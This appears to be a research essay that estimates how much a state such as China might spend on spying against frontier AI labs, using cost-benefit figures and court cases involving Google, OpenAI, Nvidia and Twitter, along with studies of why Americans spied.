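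If a Chinese service spends 20% of its budget on spying on the United States, as the CIA does on China, then spending 5% of its whole budget on the labs would take a quarter of that money, which is also needed for spying on the White House, the Pacific Fleet and the arms industry. Spending 1% would take a twentieth. Past priorities therefore justify an estimate of about 1% for a target that a service takes seriously and perhaps 5% for one that its leaders consider decisive. I know of no precedent for 10%, at least for so few targets.

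North Korea is not a clear exception, because its cyber budget pays for operations against banks, governments and companies everywhere. RAND cites an allegation that this budget is 10% to 20% of the country's military spending, or about $400 million to $800 million.

These shares give only a tentative estimate for China, because its total intelligence spending is unknown. If China spent half as much as the US national intelligence request, 1% would be about $400 million a year and 5% about $2 billion.

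The American military intelligence request for 2027 is 62% above the $30.9 billion that Congress provided for 2026, a figure given in Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026). Satellites or ordinary military needs could explain the whole increase. The larger national intelligence request did not rise from the previous year's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

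### What the secrets are worth

A state that behaved like a careful investor would keep adding money until the next dollar no longer paid for itself. More spending is worthwhile as long as

Δp × V > ΔC

where Δp is the increase in the chance of success, V is the value of the prize and ΔC is the extra cost. Suppose that stolen secrets would save a country $20 billion in research, and that a larger effort would raise the chance of getting them by 10 percentage points. The larger effort is then worth up to 10% of $20 billion, or $2 billion.

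Each further step usually buys less. With some invented figures for the same $20 billion prize:

| Step | Extra cost | Chance of success | Extra value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small team | $0.2 billion | 0% to 30% | $6 billion |
| Large operation | $1 billion | 30% to 40% | $2 billion |
| All-out effort | $3 billion | 40% to 45% | $1 billion |

The state should stop after the large operation, because the last step loses $2 billion. A minister who looked only at totals might miss this, since all three steps together cost $4.2 billion and have an expected value of $9 billion.

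No published estimate exists of what a lab's secrets are worth, so the $20 billion figure needs support. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that a leak could wipe out advantages that took "years and billions of dollars" to establish. We can also check the figure against the cost of Chinese data centres. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest for AI, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its capital cost at $6.4 billion. Better algorithms usually triple what the same hardware can do each year, so stolen methods that put a Chinese lab a full year ahead would let one site like Horinger do the work of three. That would save China the $12.8 billion cost of two more sites. With several sites like Horinger, China would save more than $20 billion.

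That calculation makes generous assumptions about the value of the theft, because the lab might have found the same methods within a few months, and getting them to work on different chips takes time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. A fair estimate could be several times lower or higher than $20 billion.

The formula also leaves out the cost of getting caught. Suppose the larger effort raises the chance of exposure by 15 percentage points, and a scandal would cost the country $10 billion in lost trade. The added expected loss is $1.5 billion, which reduces the value of the effort from $2 billion to $500 million. For China, the loss could include American chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would provide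 more AI computing power than China could make for itself until at least 2028. A government hoping for a deal on that scale would have a strong reason to restrain its spies.

### When money stops being the limit

The calculation changes if leaders believe that AGI will decide the balance of power. If they value avoiding defeat at $10 trillion, roughly half of China's annual economic output, then raising the chance of success by one percentage point is worth $100 billion, more than the entire American request for national intelligence. Almost any plan that might help is worth funding under this formula, so it no longer gives a useful ceiling. The estimate then depends on whether extra money can still raise the chance of success, and after the first billion or two a year it may do very little.

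Trained officers would probably run short first. An operation at RAND's OC5 level needs about as many people to target one lab as the KGB's Directorate T had to cover all of Western science and technology. Training them is slow and expensive. In 2020 the US Defense Department set aside $2.6 billion for cyber training, about 70 cents for every dollar it budgeted for cyber operations. Officers who handle sources in a lab would also need to know enough about machine learning to ask good questions, and people with that knowledge can earn far more working for a lab.

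Access is even harder to buy. Dean estimated that 2,000 employees have access to the leading lab's key secrets. A spy agency with $1 billion a year could spend $500,000 annually on each of them, and most would still refuse to cooperate. Most of the known atomic spies did not spy for money. If the number of employees with access later fell to 100, as Dean expected, the same budget would allow $10 million a year for each.

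Exposure also becomes more likely as an operation grows. If each approach to an employee has a 5% chance of being reported, the chance of at least one report is 64% after 20 approaches and almost certain after 100. A single report can put every lab on alert. Leaders who think AGI is decisive may care little about an ordinary diplomatic scandal, but they would care a lot about losing their only good source just before a breakthrough. They might therefore run fewer, more careful operations than leaders who wanted only commercial secrets.

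Data centres can absorb money much more easily than spying can. Epoch AI expects Horinger's cost to reach $13.3 billion by early 2028, more than three times the cost of four OC5 operations. If Chinese leaders became convinced about AGI, most of the new money would probably go into chips, power stations and researchers' salaries, much as Soviet money went into mines and reactors after Hiroshima. Even if spending on spies rose tenfold, it could still be a small part of the total.

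Sabotage might give states another reason to spend. A state with too few chips to use stolen secrets could still gain by slowing a rival down. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) says states are unlikely to invest heavily in sabotaging AI models yet, because the United States and China do not seem to be in an urgent race to build AGI. It predicts that this will change as AI becomes central to weapons. An insider with access to training data could both steal secrets and sabotage models, so a growing interest in sabotage would make infiltration more valuable, even to countries that were far behind.

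### Cheaper ways to catch up

Theft is worth only what it adds to what a country could get by other means. If legal or nearly legal methods would already save a Chinese lab $15 billion of the $20 billion, stealing the rest is worth $5 billion, and raising the chance of success by 10 percentage points is worth $500 million instead of $2 billion.

Distillation is the most important of these methods for now. Anthropic said in February 2026 that distillation lets competitors acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost, of developing them. Of the 16 million exchanges it complained about, it attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A spy could not have delivered the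 new model's abilities that quickly. The three companies had not responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, and said it had significantly shortened their timelines and cut their training costs. They also said DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it leaves out the value of the distilled data.

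Both accounts come from interested parties. Anthropic supports export controls on chips and used the episode to argue for them. The agencies also mistakenly listed GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025, though OpenAI did not release it until that August. Even so, the agencies and Anthropic agree on the main point, and the economics are plausible. The agencies wrote of billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process. Even 100 billion tokens at $50 per million would cost $5 million, half the budget of one OC4 operation.

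Distillation cannot replace espionage against unreleased models. The agencies recommended that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. If this works, a person inside the lab becomes more valuable, and states could shift more of their effort back to spies.

Open-weight models also reduce the need for theft, because anyone can download them. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) names GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 as the latest of China's striking open releases. According to the American agencies, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. By downloading a Chinese model, Russia or Iran can therefore get some of what an American lab has achieved, at no cost and with no risk to an officer. Spying on the lab would mostly put them a few months further ahead. China gains less from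 these releases, since it already has the models.

Open hiring is the closest legal substitute for a recruited insider. A company that hired 50 researchers from American labs at $4 million a year each would spend $200 million annually, twice the cost of ten OC4 operations. Those researchers could openly work full-time, explain what they had tried and train others. The company would pay, so none of this would appear in an intelligence budget. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated leaks through former employees as feasible even for the weakest attackers.

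However, a source who stays at a lab can report on later training runs, which a researcher hired away can't do. Hiring also depends on people being willing to move, and The Straits Times reported in 2026 that China was struggling to recruit foreign AI researchers. If pay, politics or American restrictions make hiring harder, China's intelligence services have more reason to get the information by spying.

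### The chips needed to use what is stolen

A thief also needs the chips to run a stolen model. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Horinger has about 113,000 Huawei chips in operation, equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite images to work out how much electricity the buildings could use, then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind it until at least 2028.

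How much this matters depends on how the thief would use the model. An intelligence service could run a stolen model to look for software flaws on a small fraction of Horinger. Automating AI research would require an enormous number of copies working at once. If the model's value rose in proportion to the number of copies, a country with a tenth of the victim's computing power would get about a tenth of the benefit. A $20 billion benefit would shrink to $2 billion, and raising the chance of a successful theft by 10 percentage points would be worth $200 million.

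The chip shortage lowers the value of stealing weights but may raise the value of stealing algorithmic secrets, because these let a country get more out of each chip. A country that cannot buy more chips at any price may value a method that triples the output of those it has more than a country that can build another data centre would. Such methods are also what a human source can most easily pass on. Using them still requires a minimum of computing power, data and skilled engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a state without these could sell what it stole to one that has them.

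China will probably remain short of chips for several years. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expected Huawei to produce roughly 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia. Huawei's main constraint for now is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

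Some reports suggest the shortage could ease sooner at individual labs. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer chips at one site, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, relayed a report that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a site with nearly six times Horinger's estimated power and switched part of it on. Four months later, Cottier and Bye found that only two of the sites they studied closely were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, so most of Z.ai's capacity may still be idle. American policy could ease the shortage faster than any of these projects through the H200 exports that the Council on Foreign Relations warned about, which would also make stolen weights much more useful.

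### A range

The estimates below are of what one large power might spend on spying on the frontier labs by every covert method, including hacking. The value estimate spreads the $2 billion from the worked example over four years, and the budget estimate uses the assumed Chinese total and the American total.

| Method | AI labs as one high priority | After recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Size of operation | About $100 million a year | About $1 billion a year |
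| Share of budget | $400 million to $800 million a year | $2 billion to $4 billion a year |
| Value of the secrets | Up to $500 million a year | No useful ceiling |

A reasonable estimate is therefore $100 million to $800 million a year while AI labs are one important target among many, and $1 billion to $4 billion a year once leaders believe AGI is near and decisive. I put more weight on the lower half of the second range, because agencies would run out of officers and access before they ran out of money.

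Getting people inside the labs would take a fairly small part of this. At RAND's implied $250,000 per officer, 200 full-time officers would cost $50 million a year. Paying 20 lab employees $1 million each, which is very generous by the standards of past espionage, would add $20 million. Even if the true total were three times as high, infiltration would cost about $200 million a year. Aschenbrenner's figure of billions is plausible for a campaign of several years that includes hacking, but it is hard to see how a service could spend that much on people alone.

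These estimates depend most on how much leaders value the prize. Doubling the cost of an officer would at most double the total cost, while raising the value of the prize from $20 billion to $10 trillion multiplies the spending that the formula can justify by 500.

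## Court cases and disclosed incidents

Saudi Arabia got help from two Twitter employees for far less than $1 million each. Ahmad Abouammo managed the company's dealings with public figures in the Middle East, and Ali Alzabarah was an engineer. In 2019 the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged* announced charges against both men and an alleged go-between for acting as illegal agents of Saudi Arabia. According to the department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, the two employees gave Saudi officials private information about Twitter users, including dissidents and government critics. Abouammo received about $300,000 and a luxury watch. A jury convicted him in August 2022.

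Alzabarah has never stood trial. The New York Times reported that Twitter's managers learned about him in late 2015, when Western intelligence officials warned them that the Saudis were cultivating him. He flew to Saudi Arabia soon after the managers confronted him.

Saudi Arabia approached people who already worked at Twitter rather than planting someone there. It wanted information about its critics, not technology, which it could buy. The charges came four years after the spying. If a foreign service recruited someone at an AI lab in 2025, a similar delay would keep the case out of court until about 2029.

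### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in May 2019 and worked on the systems in its AI data centres. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, he began stealing from the company three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology firm was courting him. The information he took covered the hardware and software that Google's supercomputers use to train large models, including chip designs meant to reduce the company's dependence on Nvidia, but did not include model weights.

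Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and then founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. According to the indictment, Google learned in December 2023, about 19 months after the copying began, that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of his own company.

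The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft* announced four counts of trade-secret theft against Ding in March 2024. A new indictment in February 2025 raised these to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage, a more serious charge that requires prosecutors to prove the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts.

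On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions, ruling that the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit China's government. He upheld the theft convictions, each of which carries up to ten years in prison. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported that he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Chhabria had scheduled the sentencing for 1 September, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported afterwards that Ding was appealing his conviction.

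Prosecutors had tied Ding to the Chinese state mainly through his own sales pitches. He cited China's national AI policies to investors, and in late 2023 he applied to a talent programme run by the Shanghai city government, promising to help China build internationally competitive computing power. A Chinese founder seeking investment would probably say this whether or not any official had asked him to steal. Nothing made public suggests that an intelligence officer ever spoke to Ding, though Chhabria's ruling does not prove that none did.

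The Chinese state may still have influenced him without giving him orders. If a government announces that it wants AI supercomputers and offers money to people who can build them, some of those people will steal the designs. A government could therefore encourage a great deal of theft without assigning any intelligence officers to it. Most of the cost would appear as industrial subsidy, which would not be included in estimates of espionage spending.

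In October 2026 the US State Department sanctioned Ding's company, as well as the Chinese startup investor MiraclePlus and three entities connected with it, accusing them of taking part in or supporting the theft. The sanctions stop Americans from buying significant stakes in them. The sanctions law covers foreigners who benefit from a serious theft of trade secrets and doesn't require the government to show that a foreign state was involved, so the sanctions don't contradict Chhabria's ruling.

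### The recording device at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer, had worked on OpenAI's product team since July 2025. On 30 September 2026, the company found a small recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room. According to the criminal complaint described in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), footage from elsewhere in the building showed Alfozan near the room about half a dozen times that month, although he was not authorized to enter it. OpenAI then put a camera in the room. The FBI says the camera recorded him coming in and checking behind the television.

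FBI agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day. Prosecutors charged him with one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January.

OpenAI said it had "no indications" at that time that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. A conference-room recorder would not capture any of those, but it would capture what executives say about research results, training schedules and unreleased models. The statement did not cover methods that someone might have described aloud.

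The recording may also have begun before the discovered device was in place. OpenAI said its AI models helped it determine that an employee had planted the device a few days before the company found it. Prosecutors later said that Alfozan's personal computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of OpenAI meetings or conversations from throughout September. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that prosecutors said many of them include discussions of what may be trade secrets. If the prosecutors are right, OpenAI failed to detect several weeks of recording.

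#### What links the case to Saudi Arabia

The complaint does not accuse Alfozan of spying for anyone, but prosecutors raised his Saudi connections when they argued against bail. They said that throughout 2025 and 2026 he exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with a member of the royal family who wanted him to come home to work on a planned AI initiative. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), the royal wrote "Saudi needs you more" in May, and Alfozan allegedly replied "100", meaning that he agreed. He is also a partner in a Saudi venture capital firm that lists a prince as a fellow partner. CNBC did not report any accusation against the prince.

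Alfozan had booked one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for himself, his wife and their infant son for 12 October. Prosecutors said the Saudi government had paid for his wife's and son's tickets, and that after the airline cancelled the flight, a member of the Saudi military booked them a flight to Qatar. The defence said this man was the wife's brother-in-law, and that she had left because of a visa problem and planned to return to support her husband. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay whatever bail the court set. Judge Alex Tse called this a "blank check" and at first kept Alfozan in custody.

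Most of these facts would be unsurprising even if he had no link to an intelligence service. A well-connected Saudi engineer at OpenAI would be an obvious hire for a Saudi AI project, and a job offer from a royal is closer to open hiring than to espionage. Saudi consulates have paid bail before for citizens accused of ordinary crimes, including an Oregon student who fled before his trial on charges of killing a teenager in a hit-and-run. The job offer does give him a possible motive for collecting OpenAI's plans, but he could have wanted them to impress a future employer, without anyone asking him to collect them.

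Prosecutors wrote that Alfozan might have wanted to improve his business prospects, to help a foreign government, "or both", and that further serious charges might follow, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). In November, his lawyers said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia. The prosecutors replied that they had not finished investigating.

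On 24 November Tse released Alfozan on a $1 million bond, AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reported. Alfozan put up half, and three old friends guaranteed the rest. He has to wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said. "The government doesn't have that."

Senior officials had been much less cautious in October. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, saying that the case showed why winning the "global super intelligence race" was a matter of national security. Someone who read only his statement might reasonably have assumed that prosecutors had charged someone with spying.

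The present evidence does not establish Saudi direction, but proof of it would change the forecast in two ways. The case would involve a rich US partner, while most of the writing is about China. It would also show a state targeting a lab's conversations, which an intelligence service would want if its leaders cared about how close the lab was to AGI.

### The Chinese effort around Nvidia's chief executive

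Nvidia isn't a frontier lab, but it makes chips, which every leading American lab depends on and China is severely short of. In November 2026 the Financial Times and The New York Times reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a romantic relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), an executive at Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. The Financial Times reported that American officials believe the MSS recruited her, and The New York Times reported that surveillance had revealed her passing information to China.

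Jensen Huang admitted the affair in a message to employees and apologised. Ma reported that Nvidia's board set up an inquiry under independent directors with an outside lawyer, and that Huang promised to cooperate. Before the inquiry was complete, the board said it had "no reason to believe" that the affair had compromised national security or Nvidia's secrets.

Megaspeed had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's chips in two years, making it one of Nvidia's largest customers in Asia. Those purchases equal about three-quarters of Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of building the Horinger data centre. In 2025 the US government investigated whether Megaspeed had helped to smuggle restricted chips into China, which Megaspeed denies. A legitimate customer of that size would have ordinary business reasons to spend time with Nvidia's leaders.

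On 5 December the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, broadly confirmed Alice Huang's ties to Chinese intelligence, according to The New York Times, as quoted by Political Wire. His confirmation matters because the earlier reports relied on unnamed officials. Such ties could range from years of paid work to occasional conversations with an officer, and his confirmation does not establish that she stole anything. The American government has not published the surveillance, and China routinely denies American accusations of espionage.

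#### Influence and theft

If the officials are right that the MSS directed the relationship, the service could have wanted information, such as Nvidia's product plans or which customers would get scarce chips. It could also have wanted influence over the man who made the decisions, which works very differently from stealing files.

When someone copies a file, investigators can often work out what was taken and when, so the company can estimate the damage and perhaps change its plans. Influence is harder to establish, because nothing is missing and the leader might have made the same decision anyway. Jensen Huang had argued in public against limits on selling chips to China, but any chief executive with such a large market to lose would have had good reason to do so. There is no public evidence that the relationship changed anything he did, and an inquiry that went through every message he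 sent might still be unable to tell whether it had.

The target of such an operation also doesn't need to know about it. An employee asked to hand over files knows that doing so is wrong, and some will refuse or report the approach. An executive who discusses export policy with a friend may notice nothing wrong, and would not count as a recruited insider.

An affair may also give an intelligence service leverage, because a married executive may pay or do a great deal to keep it secret. Once the executive admits the affair publicly, the service can no longer threaten to reveal it.

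For China, influence over Nvidia could be worth more than a stolen model. A small change in which chips Nvidia is allowed to sell, or to whom, could bring China more computing power than its own factories make in a year. One person could carry out such an operation with support from a few officers, which would cost very little compared with RAND's estimates. But a service can't gain ten times the influence by spending ten times as much, because very few people are as influential as Jensen Huang, and most of them are hard to get close to.

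If the allegations are true, they are the clearest public sign that the MSS considers the American AI industry worth a long operation against a single person. They are weaker evidence of Chinese interest in AGI, because chips would be valuable to China even if its leaders expected AI to remain an ordinary technology.

### Impostors, false applicants and recruiters

In February 2026, hackers posing as a senior Anthropic employee asked an AI policy analyst at an American think tank by email to comment on the military use of Claude. From July, they impersonated two former American officials and invited experts to join a fake policy panel or help with a Senate report on export controls. Later messages carried malware or tried to trick people into revealing their passwords, according to Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*.

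The security firm Proofpoint tied the group to China through its malware, servers and choice of targets. China has repeatedly denied American accusations of hacking. The hackers approached fewer than ten people, and Proofpoint concluded that they wanted to know how the United States makes AI policy rather than to steal technology. A government that feels threatened by export controls might well value advance notice of new rules more than another lab's code. Collecting that information by email costs almost nothing, and the MSS would want it whether or not it believed in AGI.

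Anthropic has made the most direct public statement of any lab about attempted infiltration. In a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission before its stock-market listing in November, the company said that people seeking jobs under false identities had targeted it and that it expected this to continue. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they joined, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

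Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, because investors may sue them over any they leave out. But "have been" targeted refers to past events, which Anthropic would have had no reason to invent. Constantin does not report how many applicants there were, where they came from or what they wanted. For years, North Koreans have used false identities to get remote jobs at Western companies, mostly to earn salaries for their government. A false applicant like this may work for a state and have no interest in AI secrets at first, but could be told to collect them once hired.

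Constantin's article also mentions a Russian charged with stalking employees of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces and intelligence agencies. Stalking could be an attempt to intimidate or recruit someone for a government, but people also commonly stalk for private reasons, and prosecutors can convict a stalker without proving any foreign connection. Unless they add a charge that alleges one, the case is poor evidence about espionage.

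In June 2026, the FBI seized 13 internet domains that it linked to Chinese intelligence. The domains point to a much broader way of finding sources. Online recruiters often begin with an offer of paid consulting, which lets them approach many people cheaply and see who replies. A site offering such work could attract a retired naval officer or a government economist as easily as an AI researcher. The seizure is evidence that Chinese services want American sources in general, but it does not show that they had prioritized AI labs.

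### Has anyone stolen model weights?

The International AI Safety Report 2026 stated that no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights was known as of December 2025, and none appears to have become public since. None of the cases described here is known to involve weights.

Authorised users have leaked model weights. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's first Llama model online about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an older model. There is no sign that a state was behind either leak. Both companies had already given copies to outsiders, which labs do not do with their most valuable models. Still, the leaks show that a single authorised user can leak weights.

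If a state stole a model, the theft could easily stay hidden. The lab might not notice, and an intelligence agency that used the model only internally would leave few traces for outsiders to find. If American officials discovered the theft, they might keep quiet to avoid revealing how they knew. Labs also decide for themselves what to disclose. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum where employees discussed their work. The company told its staff and board but not the FBI, because it thought the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. The public learned about the breach more than a year later, from The New York Times.

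No theft of model weights has been confirmed, which is some evidence that weights are hard to steal, or that nobody capable has tried hard enough. This evidence is much weaker than it would be for bank robberies, because a lab may not notice that its weights have been copied.

### Who gets caught, and who gets called a spy

Known cases underrepresent careful spies. The Manhattan Project's security staff missed Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass and Koval throughout the war. Governments may also choose not to prosecute spies they find, because a trial may reveal how they were caught and watching a spy can lead investigators to others. If a service has recruited anyone at a frontier lab, that person is probably more careful than someone who copies files to a personal account and publicly seeks investors.

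Alarm about spying can also lead prosecutors to treat ordinary dishonesty as espionage, or innocent behaviour as a crime. The US Justice Department started its China Initiative in 2018 to combat economic espionage, but many of its cases against academics were about whether they had disclosed their Chinese affiliations on forms. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, and prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen of MIT. The department ended the programme in 2022 after critics said it had treated people of Chinese descent as suspects. If investigators look mainly at employees from one country, most of the people they catch will come from that country, regardless of who is actually spying.

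An example with invented numbers shows how the two distortions can exist together. Suppose 100 people steal from AI labs over a decade, ten recruited by a foreign service and 90 acting for themselves. Suppose also that companies catch half of the 90 but only one of the ten recruits.

| | Acting for themselves | Recruited by a service |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves | 90 | 10 |
| Caught | 45 | 1 |

Recruits make up 10% of the thieves but only about 2% of the people caught. Suppose officials wrongly describe one in ten of the other 45 people caught as foreign spies. The public would hear of five or six spies, only one of them real, while nine real spies went unnoticed. Most public spy stories would then be wrong, and there would also be far more spying than the public knew about.

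The public cases are also too few to test the forecast. Dean estimated that about 20 employees of the leading lab would be passing secrets to China by December 2026. If each had a one-in-ten chance of being caught, we should expect only two to be caught eventually, and a delay like the one in the Twitter case would put their trials several years away. We should therefore expect roughly the same record, with no proven state recruit at a frontier lab, whether Dean is right or there are no recruits at all. Several cases within a year or two would be much more informative, especially if they included a handler's instructions.

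For now, the strength of each case depends mostly on who has been able to test the evidence. Defence lawyers challenged the government's account of Ding over 11 days in court, and the espionage part failed. Alfozan's lawyers have contested parts of the case against him at bail hearings, but his trial has not begun. Nobody outside the American government has publicly tested the evidence about Alice Huang.

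### The cases side by side

| Case | Access | Taken or attempted | How it came to light | Direction by a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter employees, Saudi Arabia | Employees with access to user data | Private information about users, including dissidents | Reportedly a warning from Western intelligence officials | Proven for Abouammo; alleged for Alzabarah |
| Linwei Ding, Google | Software engineer | Over 2,000 pages on AI data centres and chips | Google's own investigation, after about 19 months | Not proven; judge overturned the espionage convictions |
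| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | Product engineer, with no right to enter the room | Allegedly, recordings of meetings | OpenAI found a recorder behind a television | Not charged; he has pleaded not guilty |
| Alice Huang, Nvidia | Customer in a relationship with the chief executive | Allegedly, information and possibly influence | US surveillance, then press reports | Alleged by US officials; CIA director broadly confirmed ties |
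| False Anthropic employee | None | Passwords and emails of policy experts | Proofpoint's research | Alleged; China denies hacking |
| Applicants to Anthropic | None yet | Jobs under false identities | Anthropic's stock-market filing | Not known |
| Palantir employees | Not known | Alleged stalking by a Russian | Criminal charge | Not known |
| Recruitment websites | None | Alleged recruitment of Americans online | FBI seizure of 13 domains | Alleged; no known focus on AI labs |

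## Studies of insiders and the limits of screening

The recent cases at AI companies are too few to show what kind of person becomes a recruited insider. The US Defense Department has a much larger collection of cases, mostly involving people who betrayed government secrets. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analyses 209 American citizens who spied against their country or tried to. The research centre that published it was set up in response to the case of one of them, John Walker, a navy radioman who sold secrets for about 20 years.

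The centre's researchers built the database from press reports, biographies and published case histories, and searched classified files for some of the missing information. They included people convicted of espionage or related crimes. They also included people who had fled, died, received immunity or pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, if there was clear evidence that they had spied. Herbig then divided the 209 people by when they started spying: 68 between 1947 and 1979, 74 in the 1980s, and 67 from 1990 to 2015.

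The database has no foreign citizens, who make up a large part of the staff at AI labs, and only one person in it was convicted of economic espionage. It also leaves out spies who have not been identified. Herbig found that the share who spied for five years or more fell from 37% in the first group to 18% in the last, and called this heartening. Part of the fall may not be real, because someone who began in 2005 and stayed hidden for 15 years could not appear in a study that ended in 2015.

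### Why people spied

By Herbig's count, 37 of the 67 people in the most recent group, or 55%, spied at least partly for money. She gives the figure as 28% in her summary, but that is money's share of all the motives she recorded, and most people had more than one. The table also converts her other counts to shares of people.

| Motive | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 60% | 78% | 55% |
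| Divided loyalties | 25% | 24% | 45% |
| Disgruntlement | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| Ingratiation | 9% | 16% | 33% |
| Recognition | 3% | 9% | 27% |
| Thrills | 15% | 14% | 7% |
| Coercion | 10% | 3% | 3% |

"Divided loyalties" means putting another country or a cause ahead of the United States. "Ingratiation" means spying to please someone, such as a lover, a friend or the officer running the operation. Seven of the 67 recent spies acted for money alone, compared with 26 of the 74 who started in the 1980s. Money was the main or only motive for 25 of the recent group, and divided loyalties for 24.

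These labels are rough. The coders mostly had to infer motives from published accounts, and spies tend to describe their own motives generously after their arrest. A spy who sells secrets for money can also have another motive. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, later said he had wanted the money as proof that he "was not a failure".

### Volunteers and recruits

Most of the spies volunteered. Of the 66 people in the recent group whose route into spying is known, 39 volunteered and 27 were recruited. Friends or relatives recruited 11 of those 27, and foreign intelligence services directly recruited the other 16, about a quarter of the 66.

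This limits what extra spending on recruitment can achieve. If ten people at AI labs were spying and they divided in the same way, six would be volunteers and foreign services would have directly recruited two or three. Doubling that direct recruitment would raise the total only to about 12. However, a state that makes it widely known that it wants AI secrets could attract more volunteers at almost no cost, and a bigger service could handle them better.

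### Foreign ties and clearances

At least 31 of the 67 recent spies had relatives abroad, and 23 were naturalised citizens. Divided loyalties motivated 17 of those 23, but also 13 of the 44 who were born in the United States. Herbig warned against blaming the rise in divided loyalties on naturalised citizens alone. Her figures can't show how likely someone with foreign relatives is to spy, because she didn't compare the spies with similar people who never spied. Tens of millions of Americans have relatives abroad, and she found 31 spies among them in 25 years.

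Security clearances were a weaker barrier than one might expect. In the recent group, 29 people had no clearance when they started, up from 12 in the first group. Some had an accomplice with access, such as a husband or a friend. Others stole documents or remembered secrets from a job they had left. Many of the 29 passed on only unclassified information, so the figure overstates the problem. But a lab that vets only its current researchers could miss a former employee who remembers how a training method works.

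### What spies were paid

Of the 50 recent spies whose payments are known, 34 received nothing and only three received $100,000 or more. Across all three periods, four people made at least $1 million. About half of the 34 unpaid spies were caught before delivering anything, and another quarter did not want money. The figures therefore understate what a service will pay for good material.

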